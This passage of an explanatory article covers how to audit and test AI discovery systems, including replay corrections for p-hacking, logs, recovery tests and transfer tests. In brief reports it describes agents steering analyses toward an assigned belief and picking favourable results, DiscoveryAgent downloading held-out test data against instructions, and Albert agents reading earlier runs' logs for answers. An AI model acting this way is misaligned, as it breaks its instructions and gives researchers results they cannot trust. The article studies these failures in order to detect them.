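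The difference probably arose because Asher and colleagues' agents were estimating an effect that a published study had already defined, while Gunsilius and colleagues' agents could choose what to report. A discovery system is closer to the second case, since its whole task is to return a good result. Some of the agents corrected their p-values for multiple testing, but this did not solve the problem because they had decided which tests to count after looking at the data.

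An agent may bias its analysis even when nobody asks it for a particular finding. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) told agents to analyse data rigorously and gave each one a short statement of belief, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state, or that immigration strengthens it. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten rounds and reported one. Agents given opposite beliefs reached opposing conclusions from the same survey. The gap between the two groups' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views on immigration. A smaller gap remained when the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no connection with attitudes to welfare.

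In the first round, the two groups of agents got nearly identical results. Their results then diverged because each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next. When a simple model showed a weak negative association, an agent with the anti-immigration belief took it as a consistent finding. An agent with the opposite belief attributed an almost identical result to differences between countries and added controls for them. A competent analyst might do either. At the end, the agents also tended to choose, from the 100 results they had, one that suited their belief.

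### Replaying the search

Nobody can make a human researcher forget the data and start again, but one can do this with an agent. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct a p-value after the fact. They take many random subsets of the data and run the agent's chosen analysis on each one, to see whether it gives a p-value at least as low as the original. Then they reset the agent, give it the subset and see whether it chooses the same analysis again. Let *a* be how often it does so on the subsets where the analysis looks that good, and *b* how often on the others. Then

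corrected *p* = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.03. If it chooses the analysis equally often on both kinds of subset, *a* and *b* cancel and the p-value stays at 0.03. If it chooses the analysis on 80% of the favourable subsets and 20% of the others, the corrected p-value is 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.194), or 0.11, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction reduced the false positive rate to nearly 5%.

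Replays can also be used to check an agent's own account of its work. On data about immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time, so there was nothing to correct.

The method requires the agent to arrive at the same analysis reasonably often. A system that writes theories as programs will rarely write the same program twice, so the correction would be hard to apply to one of DisCo's or AUTO-PSYCH's theories. Miao and colleagues propose a looser measure, the *m-value*. Agents carry out many defensible analyses of the same question, and the m-value is the share of those analyses that give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. A low m-value means that the reported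 result is unusual among the results that someone could reasonably have published, but the result could still be right, since the unusual analysis may be the best one.

### The paper alone is not enough

Miao and colleagues also had reviewers look for major errors in the agents' analyses, giving them about as much detail as a typical publication contains. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 analyses, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40, although the agents had reached opposing conclusions. The reviewers had missed little, since most of the analyses were sound individually. The bias came from which of the 100 the agent had reported.

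Luo and colleagues measured how much the logs help. For each of the four faults, they gave Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 research projects, half of which had the fault. The model was right 51.4% of the time with only the paper, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and 74.0% of the time when it also had the logs and code. For post-hoc selection, the share of real cases it caught rose from 32% to 67%.

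That is a clear improvement, but 74% is not enough to rely on. Even with the logs, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Suppose 100 of 1,000 projects have a certain fault. The model would flag about 78 of them, but also 270 of the 900 sound ones, so fewer than one flag in four would be correct. The researchers also planted some of the faults by hand, because the two systems had not produced enough.

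Newer auditors do much better when the log is well organised. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a discovery system that saves every query, result and version of its code in a structured record. The researchers took 50 claims from the system's work on classifying stars, exaggerated 25 of them and had an AI auditor look for the false ones. The auditor's F1 score, which is 1 if it finds every false claim and raises no false alarms, was 0.965 with the record and 0.268 with only the report. It did worse on the logs of two other systems. In one case, the researchers deleted a warning that the system had used the same validation data both to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the deletion because the evidence was scattered over separate experiments.

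Human reviewers also did better with the record and an AI auditor to question. Four people given an hour, a paper and its code submitted 21 suspected errors, one of which matched an error the researchers had planted. Four others, who also had the record and the auditor, submitted 33, of which 14 matched. The groups were tiny, and the planted errors suited the method because they were designed to contradict the record. But the audits also caught a real problem. DiscoveryAgent had disobeyed its instructions by downloading held-out test data for a protein task. An auditor traced the download to a particular round, and the researchers blocked the source and reran the later rounds from an earlier checkpoint.

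*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a far larger experiment, which Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues reported in a November preprint. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another's work. For 1.92 million figures in these studies, a ledger recorded which output files they came from. When agents recomputed headline findings from those files, they reproduced every claim they tested. The agents also reported their failures, as only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Many agents also admitted mistakes before publishing. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 did so openly, making 32 corrections in total. In a later case, an agent found leaked answers in its own submission and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer significant.

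The self-corrections are encouraging, but they don't show how many errors went unnoticed. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, and agents from the same model family shared blind spots. Referees who read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. Running the code was far more informative. One editor turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. Of the 156 criticisms referees had called major, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones.

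Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% wrongly treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was no effect. A ledger would not reveal this mistake because the numbers are correct.

An AI auditor's verdict can also depend on its instructions. Balani and Panda gave a language model summaries of statistical results and varied only how they asked for an assessment. With a neutral request, the model never misjudged a summary that described a genuine effect. When they asked it to be as brutally critical as possible, it wrongly cast doubt on the effect in 29 of 30 responses. An auditor told to find fault will probably find some, so including a few results known to be sound would help show whether its criticism can be trusted.

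### What to request from the developers

Someone who has to decide whether to rely on a theory should ask its developers for:

- the full instructions to the system, including every change that someone made after seeing results
- the number of runs they started, including abandoned ones, and how they chose the run they published
- every candidate theory with its scores, not only the winner
- the rule that selected the winner, and a list of the scores it could see
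- a record of each time the system or its developers used the held-out data, and of everything the system downloaded
- the code and output files, with a link from each reported number to the file it came from
- the exact versions of the models and settings, so that others can replay the search
- the origin of the data, including who the participants were, what they earned and whom the researchers excluded.

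Developers could still edit the log before handing it over. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) recommends logs that a system can add to but nobody can delete from, and a digital fingerprint of every file, which make it harder to change the record unnoticed. A final score on data the system could not access during the search is also worth requesting. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, combines such a test with a log of the search to help separate robust improvements from ones that only fit the sample. Publicly committing to the analysis before the data exist would do more, but it is too late for that once the search is over.

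### What an audit cannot reveal

Some of the selection is never logged. A researcher may try three datasets and mention one, or rephrase the question after a disappointing run on another computer. Gunsilius and colleagues exclude such human selection from their method because nobody can replay it. An audit also can't establish where a language model got an idea. The log shows when the model proposed an interference theory of memory, but not whether it would have proposed it without reading a hundred papers about interference.

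Even a complete and honest record does not establish that the theory is true. Queen and colleagues note that their audits measure how well an auditor detects errors in a record, not scientific correctness. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes how University of Washington students using AutoDiscovery, a system that searches datasets for surprising results, had to decide whether each result was a discovery, a coincidence or a problem with the data. In one dataset, the system found a correlation suggesting that routine tests of a battery's health might make it age faster. Finding out whether the tests cause the wear would take a controlled experiment.

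Above all, an audit of the search will usually miss an artifact in the data. In the invented memory experiment, the system could have tried a single theory, used the 80 held-out participants exactly once and logged everything, and the theory would still be wrong because people got bored. An auditor of the choices13k theory could have confirmed that its makers tested it properly and learned how much the workers earned, but could not have learned how many of them were guessing. An audit can sometimes find an artifact when the system collects its own data. For example, the error that left AUTO-PSYCH's questions in a fixed order was in a template, where an auditor could have found it.

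## Testing the system where the right answer is known

A search can pass an audit and still reach the wrong theory. To learn how often this happens with a particular discovery system, researchers need problems whose answers they already know. In a *recovery test*, they choose a mechanism, use it to generate data, and give the system only the data. They then compare the system's theory with the mechanism.

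For the invented memory experiment, researchers could write a program that simulates people who get bored but whose memory never gets worse. If the system then proposed the interference theory, the researchers would know the theory was wrong, whereas with real participants they could only suspect it.

### Two mechanisms that fit the same data

A system can make good predictions and still fail such a test. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed language models in simulated rooms where the laws of physics had been changed. In one room, a red ball turned blue and a blue ball turned red when they collided. When they collided again, they returned to their original colours. This could be because colliding balls swap colours, or because each ball flips to the other colour regardless of what it hits.

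| Collision | If balls swap colours | If each ball flips | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue | Colours trade places | Colours trade places | Colours traded places |
| The same two again | Original colours return | Original colours return | Original colours returned |
| Red and red | Both stay red | Both turn blue | Both stayed red |

Both laws predict collisions between red and blue balls perfectly, so a held-out test on a thousand more such collisions would not distinguish them. OpenAI's model GPT-6-Astra distinguished them by colliding two red balls. A recovery test therefore has to include cases where rival mechanisms predict different outcomes, or compare the system's stated theory directly with the hidden one.

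### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a neural network that predicts planetary orbits had also learned the law behind them. They simulated planets moving around a sun under Newton's law of gravitation and recorded sequences of their positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots, on 10 million of these sequences to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be perfect). Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

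A transformer does not state a theory, so the researchers needed an indirect way to find out what it had learned. They reasoned that a network that had learned Newton's law should need only a few examples to work out the force on a planet:

F = G × *m₁m₂* / *r²*

Here *m₁* and *m₂* are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network a little further on the planets of our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the positions. It predicted the remaining forces poorly.

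They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran symbolic regression on its predictions. They did this for five random samples, which they call galaxies.

| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/*r* + *m₂*) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m₁*)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / *m₁*)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m₁*) |
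| 5 | cos(cos(e^*m₂*)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three don't include the distance. To check that the method could find the right law, the researchers applied it to a simple predictor given the true masses, positions and velocities. This time the regression recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, which may be too strong. The same network made all the predictions, and the samples were drawn at random from one test set. The five formulas could therefore be bad summaries of a single messy function, though that function would still not be Newton's law.

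The comparison was also a little unfair because the network could not have inferred a planet's mass from the positions. A planet's orbit around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass. The researchers partly corrected for this by including two known forces from each test system in the extra training. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and got another wrong formula, *m₁* / e^*r*.

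Networks trained on the board game Othello suggest how a model can predict well with little understanding. They almost always chose a legal next move. When researchers trained one of them to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong. But the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one, so the network had still learned enough about the board to do what its training rewarded.

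### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit network had failed. One cause was the format of its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary code, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other, which it only partly did. Liu and colleagues used the actual coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not grow. They then varied how many past positions they gave the network.

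With 100 positions as input, the network's internal values encoded the shape of the orbit's ellipse more accurately (R² of about 0.998) than the force (about 0.9). With only two positions, the order reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The network with the longer input continued a curve, as Kepler might have done, while the one with the shorter input had what it needed to calculate a force, as Newton did.

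The network that fitted ellipses predicted better because noise affects a curve fitted to 100 positions less than a calculation from two. Anyone who chose the network with the lowest error would have chosen the wrong one for finding Newton's law. The ellipses correctly describe these orbits, but they would be of little use in a system with two suns.

Liu and colleagues settled on two positions because, under Newton's laws, a planet's next position depends only on its current and previous ones. They also had to know what a force is to look for one inside the network. A researcher looking for an unknown law has neither advantage. If testers adjust a discovery system until it finds the answer they already know, they learn little about how it will do without their help.

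### Albert in worlds with altered laws

Newton's law of gravity appears often in the text that language models learn from, so a test with ordinary gravity would not show whether a model had discovered the law or remembered it. Several groups have therefore built simulated worlds whose laws differ from those in textbooks.

*Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, introduces Albert, a closed-loop discovery system that runs a language model in five roles. An Explorer takes the first measurements. A Theorist then proposes hypotheses with experiments to test them, a Director picks an experiment, and a Technician carries it out. A Chronicler condenses the log when it gets too long. The cycle repeats until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours pass.

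Albert worked in five worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each world had about five hidden rules, and Albert had three to six simulated instruments to find them. ARIA keeps the rules secret to keep them out of the training data of future models.

Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world with GPT-5.5 but only two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the causal world, it found every rule with Gemini 3.5 Flash and missed one with GPT-5.5. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics, and some rules in these worlds were missed by every model ARIA tried. Both models, the newest in the test, did much better than those from six months before.

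The chemistry result is good evidence that a language model can follow data that contradict what it learned in training. But the scoring was generous. In *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, the full report by Albert's makers, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) counted the best of three runs and deducted nothing for false rules. A model that found three rules and invented two more would get the same score as one that found only those three. The score therefore doesn't measure how often the system's stated rules are false, which is what someone relying on a theory most needs to know. Several of the worlds also had almost no noise.

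Another problem in early runs was that some agents found the logs of previous attempts and tried to read the answers there instead of doing experiments. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, since old logs are useful evidence, but they isolated the later runs from one another.

### Scoring the explanation separately

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) scored predictions and explanations separately. It used 22 worlds with unusual forces, and some of these worlds also had invisible particles or extra dimensions. A language model places test particles, sees where they go, and then submits a short written explanation and a program that predicts their motion. The model passes only if the program's error is below 10% of the variance in the particles' motion and another language model, using a marking scheme written by people, gives the explanation at least 0.9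 out of 1.

GPT-5.5 had the lowest prediction error, about a fifth of Claude Opus 4.7's. Their average explanation scores were nearly the same (0.59 and 0.61), but Claude passed more worlds. With extra experiments after the fourth round, GPT-5.5's prediction error kept falling but its explanations hardly improved, while Claude's explanations kept improving. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers in it. Both models did badly in worlds with hidden structure.

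Claude passed half the worlds when it had five attempts at each, but only 26% when it had one. The 26% is more relevant to someone who wants to use such a system on a real problem, because with no known answer to check against, nobody could tell which of the five attempts was right.

Even the newest models did worse in the simulated rooms that Yang and colleagues described in October. The task was harder because the researchers did not tell the models that there was a law to find. A report counted as a discovery only if it stated the law correctly and the model's own experiments supported every claim. GPT-6-Astra managed this in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. GPT-6-Astra's reports were nearly always well supported but often incomplete. In one, it established that the red balls it had tested attracted each other, but not how the attraction depended on distance or whether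 it applied to other red balls. Claude Opus 5 stated the right law in 16.7% of its runs, but never with enough evidence. When the researchers told GPT-6-Astra to look for an altered law and gave it a clue, it made a discovery in 28.6% of its runs.

They also included a room with ordinary physics, where there was nothing to discover. Across all models, the judge rejected 36.1% of the reports from this room for announcing a law that did not exist or for explaining ordinary physics without enough evidence. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, concluded that a decorative grey tile had low friction because a ball had rolled further on it, but the ball had already been moving before each push. The judge rejected none of GPT-6-Astra's reports from this room. A recovery test without such a control can overrate a system that finds a law in every dataset, because that system will also find the laws that are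 there.

### How SynPAT builds theories

People have to invent most of these worlds one at a time. *SynPAT* (Srivastava, Lenchner and colleagues, 2025) automates the work for physical theories. Its program first generates a set of random equations with matching units, which are the *axioms* of an imaginary theory, and discards the set if the axioms contradict one another. It then derives a consequence that contains only the variables an imaginary scientist could measure.

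A real theory shows how this works. Take two bodies in orbit around their common centre of mass, with masses *m₁* and *m₂*, distances *d₁* and *d₂* from the centre, angular speed *w*, and a force *F* between them. The axioms are:

*d₁m₁* = *d₂m₂*

*F*(*d₁* + *d₂*)² = G*m₁m₂*

*F* = *m₂d₂w²*

Replacing *F* in the second equation with the right-hand side of the third, and dividing by *m₂*, gives *d₂w²*(*d₁* + *d₂*)² = G*m₁*. The first equation then turns this into

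*w²*(*d₁* + *d₂*)³ = G(*m₁* + *m₂*)

which is Kepler's third law. The force has disappeared, so a scientist could discover the law without ever measuring one. SynPAT does this kind of elimination with a standard algebraic method, Gröbner bases.

To make matching data, SynPAT picks random values for all but one of the measured variables, solves the equation for the last one, and repeats this to get 1,000 data points. It then adds random noise. SynPAT can also replace one axiom with a false one and leave the data unchanged. This resembles the position of physicists before relativity, who had good data and a partly wrong theory.

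Srivastava and colleagues tried five existing programs on 36 of these problems. Four used only the data, and the fifth, AI Hilbert, also used the axioms. The table shows how many of the 36 hidden laws each program recovered.

| Program | No noise | 0.1% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Hilbert, correct axioms | 23 | 17 | 8 |
| AI Hilbert, one false axiom | 12 | 7 | 3 |
| AI Feynman | 16 | 3 | 1 |
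| PySR | 15 | 9 | 1 |
| GPG | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| Bayesian Machine Scientist | 10 | 5 | 3 |

A correct background theory helped a great deal. But with one false axiom and no noise, AI Hilbert did worse than three of the programs that had no theory. None of these programs is a language model, but a language model also starts with a background theory, which comes from its training text. Testing language-model systems on problems with a false axiom would show how easily they abandon an assumption that the data contradict.

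Noise reduced recovery even more. AI Feynman recovered 16 laws from perfect data but only three with 0.1% noise. The kind of noise matters too. Srivastava and colleagues used mostly Gaussian noise, which pushes measurements up and down at random, and they write that it is a poor model of systematic error, such as an instrument that measures something other than what its users think. The guessing in choices13k was closer to systematic error, because it moved every observed share towards one half.

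### DisCo's check for implausible models

With real data, the right answer is unknown, but some theories can be ruled out without it. DisCo, the system that writes models of human behaviour as programs, rejects these before it scores them. Its *Validator* runs each program twice on the same input to check that the output is the same. It also checks that the program does not use the choice it is supposed to predict. To detect programs that use data from future trials, it corrupts the data from later trials and checks whether earlier predictions change. A second component, the *Cleaner*, looks for parameters that duplicate one another or hardly vary between people, and has the language model remove or merge them.

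Kwon and colleagues switched off both checking components on a planning task. When the search started from a simple learning model, the average fit score improved from 221 to 158 (lower is better), but scores varied widely between runs, and 17.8% of the programs that entered the pool gave different outputs for the same input. When the search started from a more elaborate model, the score barely changed (from 221 to 225), so the checks don't always matter this much.

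The Validator is easy to pass. The interference theory of memory would pass, since it is deterministic and doesn't look ahead. The Validator can rule out a program as a model of what a participant did, but many wrong models will pass.

Some of DisCo's models make predictions that could distinguish them from rival models. In one of its tasks, people choose repeatedly among three options, and the best option changes every 15 trials. The textbook model explains differences between people by how strongly they react to good and bad outcomes, while DisCo's model explains them by how fast people forget the value of options they haven't chosen lately. If DisCo's model is right, then the longer people have left an option alone, the longer they should take to switch to it once it becomes good. An experiment could test this prediction, much as GPT-6-Astra collided two red balls as a test.

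### What a good result supports

A system that passes a recovery test can use data to reach an answer its training would not have suggested, at least when the noise is like that in the test. This is a reason to take its theories more seriously, but it does not show that any particular theory about the real world is true.

A system's proposal is weaker evidence for a mechanism if the system often proposes that mechanism when a rival is the right one. Suppose researchers test the memory system on many simulated datasets, and it proposes interference for 90% of the datasets that interference produced and 60% of those that boredom produced. If it then proposes interference for the real data, the odds in favour of interference go up by a factor of only 90/60, or 1.5. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should now put interference at 60%. If the system had proposed interference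 for only 10% of the boredom datasets, the same proposal would raise the odds ninefold, and interference would be 90% likely.

This calculation assumes that one of the two explanations is right and that the simulated data resemble the real data. The simulation should therefore have as many participants and as much noise as the real experiment, and the system should receive the data in the same form, whether group averages or individual answers. Researchers who have never thought of boredom will not simulate it, so their recovery test will not detect it.

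A recovery test also cannot correct flaws in the data. The choices13k data include guessing, so even a system that always found the mechanism behind its data would have arrived at a theory that included it.

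## Testing the theory on data from another source

Only a comparison with laboratory data revealed how noisy the answers in choices13k were. A transfer test is a deliberate comparison of this kind. The examiner picks a source that differs from the first in whatever may have caused an artifact, freezes the theory, decides which of its parameters may change, and scores it against simple rivals. If the theory fails, the examiner still has to find out why, because a true theory can also do badly on new data.

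### Choosing the source

For the invented memory experiment, a supervised laboratory is a good second source because people there are less likely to get bored and stop reading. Another recruitment website with the same fee would be a poor one.

The two sources should otherwise be as similar as possible. If the laboratory also used a longer list of words and the theory failed, nobody could tell whether the supervisor or the list was the cause. With several sources, the examiner can change one thing at a time, first giving the same words to different people and then different words to the same kind of people.

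The choice of test can decide which theory does best. In 2022, He, Analytis and Bhatia compared 58 models of risky choice on 19 datasets, and the best was a version of cumulative prospect theory, the later form of prospect theory. They had left out BEAST, the model based on mental simulation, because it has no formula that standard methods can fit. In *Beyond analytic bounds* (2024), Agassi and Plonsky repeated the comparison with BEAST included. Prospect theory still did best on gambles researchers had designed by hand, but BEAST matched or beat it when the gambles were selected at random and the models had to predict the choices of people whose data had not been used in fitting.

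Researchers who design gambles by hand often have existing theories in mind, which may give those theories an advantage. If the goal is to apply a theory to people outside the original study, testing it on new people is also more relevant than testing it on new choices by the same people.

### Freezing the theory and deciding what to refit

Before anyone looks at the new data, the examiner should save the exact program, including its constants and the code that prepares the data. If the developers change the theory after a disappointing score, they need a third dataset to test the new version.

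Deciding which parameters may change is harder. If all of them are fixed, a theory may fail only because the new participants have better memories, but if all of them are free, it may fit almost anything. Suppose the interference theory has two adjustable parameters, the accuracy at the start of the test and the strength of the interference. Its simpler rival has one, a constant level of accuracy. The table gives their mean squared errors on the invented laboratory data, where accuracy stayed between 88% and 90%.

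| What may change | Interference theory | Constant accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0286 | 0.0197 |
| The overall level | 0.0106 | 0.0001 |
| Everything | 0.00002 | 0.0001 |

In the middle row, the examiner shifts the interference theory's whole curve up until it starts at 100%. This reduces the theory's error below the rival's original 0.0197, so it would appear to fit better than the rival if the examiner forgot to refit the rival too.

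In the last row, the interference theory fits best, but only when interference is made less than a tenth as strong as it was online. Nothing in the theory explains why a supervisor would weaken interference that much, so the refit is evidence against the theory despite its excellent score. Refitting a parameter that describes the participants or the equipment is reasonable, but one that describes the mechanism should stay fixed unless the theory gave a reason in advance for it to change. Reporting the error both with and without refitting lets readers judge for themselves.

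Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, measured how much of a theory's success comes from fitting. She drew each theory's parameters at random from the range that earlier researchers consider plausible, rather than fitting them to the data, and calculated how much of the predictable variation in people's valuations of gambles the theory captured. Cumulative prospect theory kept 66% of the score it had when fitted, and expected utility theory kept 85%. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people give extra weight to payoffs that fall short of their expectations, kept only 3%, so nearly all of its success came from fitting. A newly discovered theory has no earlier research to supply plausible values, so the values from the first dataset have to be used instead.

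### Three measures of transfer

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) defines three measures for such tests. A method *ρ* is anything that turns data into predictions, such as fitting the parameters of prospect theory or training a neural network. *ρ*(A) is the model that the method produces from sample A, and *e*(*ρ*(A), B) is that model's average error on sample B.

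The *transfer error* is the error on the new sample:

transfer error = *e*(*ρ*(A), B)

The *normalised transfer error* divides this by the lowest error that any method in a chosen set R achieves when researchers fit it to the new sample itself:

normalised transfer error = *e*(*ρ*(A), B) / min *e*(*ρ′*(B), B), where *ρ′* ranges over R

The *transfer deterioration* divides by the error that the same method would have had if researchers had fitted it to the new sample:

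transfer deterioration = *e*(*ρ*(A), B) / *e*(*ρ*(B), B)

In an invented example, researchers predict how many words from a list of 60 each person will remember. They fit a simple formula and a flexible algorithm to data from Canada and test both on data from Chile. They also test a rule that always predicts 30 words. The error is the typical difference between the number of words predicted and the number remembered.

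| | Simple formula | Flexible algorithm | Always 30 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted in Canada, tested in Chile (transfer error) | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Fitted in Chile, tested in Chile | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Normalised transfer error | 6/4 = 1.5 | 9/4 = 2.25 | 10/4 = 2.5 |
| Transfer deterioration | 6/5 = 1.2 | 9/4 = 2.25 | 10/10 = 1 |

An error of six words is hard to judge on its own, because memory in Chile might be very unpredictable. The normalised error of 1.5 compares it with the best fit anyone achieved there. Transfer deterioration helps researchers decide whether to collect new data. Retraining the algorithm on data from Chile would cut its error by more than half, while refitting the formula would reduce its error only slightly. But low deterioration doesn't mean a theory is good, because the rule that always predicts 30 words has the lowest possible deterioration and the worst predictions.

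Both ratios are slightly biased against the transferred model. They compare its error on data it has not seen with the error of a model fitted to that same data. A very flexible algorithm can fit a small sample almost perfectly by memorising it, which makes every transferred model look bad. As a remedy, Andrews and colleagues mention calculating the comparison error by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting the comparison model to part of the new sample and testing it on the rest.

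### From many sources to a forecast

Someone who wants to use the theory in a third country needs to know how large its error might be there. With samples from many sources, researchers can fit the theory to each one and test it on each of the others. Each test gives a transfer error, so 44 sources give 44 × 43 = 1,892 of them. Andrews and colleagues pool these errors and use the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile as a *forecast interval* for the error on a new source.

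The interval contains the new error with a probability of at least

2*τ* × (*n* − *r*) / (*n* + 1) − 1

where *n* is the number of sources, *r* is how many of them each fit uses, and *τ* is the upper percentile as a fraction. With *n* = 44, *r* = 1 and *τ* = 0.95, the result is 81%.

The guarantee is less than 90% because the new source is missing from the pool. The errors form a table with a row for each source used for fitting and a column for each source used for testing. The new source would add a 45th row and column. If nothing sets it apart from the others, its error is equally likely to be any entry in the larger table, but the researchers have seen only 43/45 of those entries. The guarantee has to allow for the possibility that the rest are large.

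The guarantee depends on the number of sources, and adding participants to each source does not improve it. Suppose researchers take the largest error they have seen as an upper limit for the error on the next source. With ten sources, the limit will hold with probability at least 9/11, or 82%. They would need 19 sources to guarantee 90%. With two, as in the comparison of choices13k with CPC15, the guaranteed probability is only one in three. Such a comparison can expose a problem with a theory, but it gives little idea of how the theory would do on a third dataset.

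The calculation also assumes that the sources are *exchangeable*, meaning that before seeing the data, we have no reason to expect any one of them to be more unusual than the others. In practice, the new source has to come about in the same way as the old ones. If all 44 samples came from bored online participants, the interval would not be guaranteed to hold for a laboratory sample. The assumption also fails if researchers run their experiments wherever it is convenient and then apply the theory somewhere else.

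The method also fails when a policy changes, because data from before a new tax and data from after it are not interchangeable. Andrews and colleagues point out that the method can still work if there are many earlier cases with data from before and after a change, with each before-and-after pair treated as one source.

### Predicting the value of a lottery

Andrews and colleagues applied the method to 44 groups of participants from 14 published papers. The participants had stated their *certainty equivalents* for lotteries with two possible prizes. A person who would be equally happy with $3 for sure or a 50% chance of $10 has a certainty equivalent of $3 for that lottery. The researchers compared expected utility theory and cumulative prospect theory with two flexible algorithms, including a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

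They first ran a held-out test within each group. The flexible algorithms did better than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, so anyone choosing by held-out score would usually have chosen an algorithm. The differences were small, though. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility theory's was 1.21 times.

The researchers then fitted each method to one group and tested it on another. The 81% forecast interval for the normalised transfer error ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both could carry over almost perfectly, but when the random forest did badly, its error was much larger than prospect theory's usually was. The random forest's error was sometimes far higher than prospect theory's and rarely far lower.

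The gap shrank when the researchers fitted each method to three groups instead of one, so part of the algorithms' problem was a lack of varied data. The groups also may not be exchangeable, because 30 of the 44 came from a single study of different countries. When the researchers treated each of the 14 papers as one source, the algorithms still transferred worse. They also calculated worst-case upper limits for a new group that came from a different population of groups than the old ones. However large they allowed this difference to be, prospect theory's limit was never above the random forest's at any percentile from the median up.

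### New questions and new answers

The flexible algorithms' poor transfer does not seem to come from learning quirks of one group that don't hold in the next. Andrews and colleagues tested this explanation on the 30 groups from the study of different countries. All but one had valued the same 27 lotteries, and the other had valued 23 of them. If the algorithms had been learning each group's quirks, they should have transferred badly here too, but the forecast intervals for the transfer error were indistinguishable across methods.

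In a *covariate shift*, the questions change between datasets, but people would still answer any given question the same way. In a *model shift*, the questions stay the same, but people answer them differently. Andrews and colleagues illustrate the difference with a lottery that pays $10 or nothing with equal probability. If one group values it at $3, expected utility theory and a simple decision tree, both fitted to that answer, predict that the next group will also value it at $3. If the next group says $4, both predictions are off by $1.

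Suppose the next group values a different lottery at $11. This lottery has a 10% chance of paying $20 and a 90% chance of paying $10. Expected utility theory predicts slightly less than $11. The decision tree was trained on only one answer, so it predicts $3, although the lottery can't pay less than $10.

To check that the questions were responsible in the real data, Andrews and colleagues tried to predict the ratio of the random forest's transfer error to prospect theory's, using only facts about the lotteries and not people's answers. The best constant guess had a mean squared error of 2.57, and their best model reduced this to 0.76. In three of the groups, every lottery offered the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied, so a random forest trained on one of these groups could not learn the effect of changing the prizes. A simple rule predicted that such a forest's error would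 be 5.47 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.43 times for a forest trained on any other group.

Before collecting new data, an examiner can spot some of the risk by checking how much the original questions varied in ways that matter for the intended use.

The study is weaker evidence about model shift. One research project had collected all 30 samples, and the normalised errors in that part of the analysis stayed below about 1.3, so the groups may have answered in similar ways. The result shows that flexibility does not always lead to bad transfer, but not how well either kind of model predicts choices when groups behave very differently, as they seem to have done in choices13k and CPC15. Prospect theory's advantage with new lotteries is therefore no reason to expect that a more constrained theory trained on choices13k would have predicted the laboratory choices well.

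When a discovery system writes its theory as a short program, the theory has a structure that can extend to new questions, as prospect theory does. New questions are the best test of whether that structure is right. Giving the old questions to new people tests whether the original participants were typical. Researchers should run both tests on a theory meant for wide use, preferably separately.

### Combining a theory with a learning algorithm

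If structure helps with new questions and flexible algorithms predict slightly better on old ones, it makes sense to combine them, as Plonsky and colleagues did in their hybrid of BEAST and machine learning. According to the 2019 version of their paper, the hybrid won a competition to predict choices between gambles. Competitors had data on 210 problems and had to predict choices in 60 more, which the organisers published only after the deadline.

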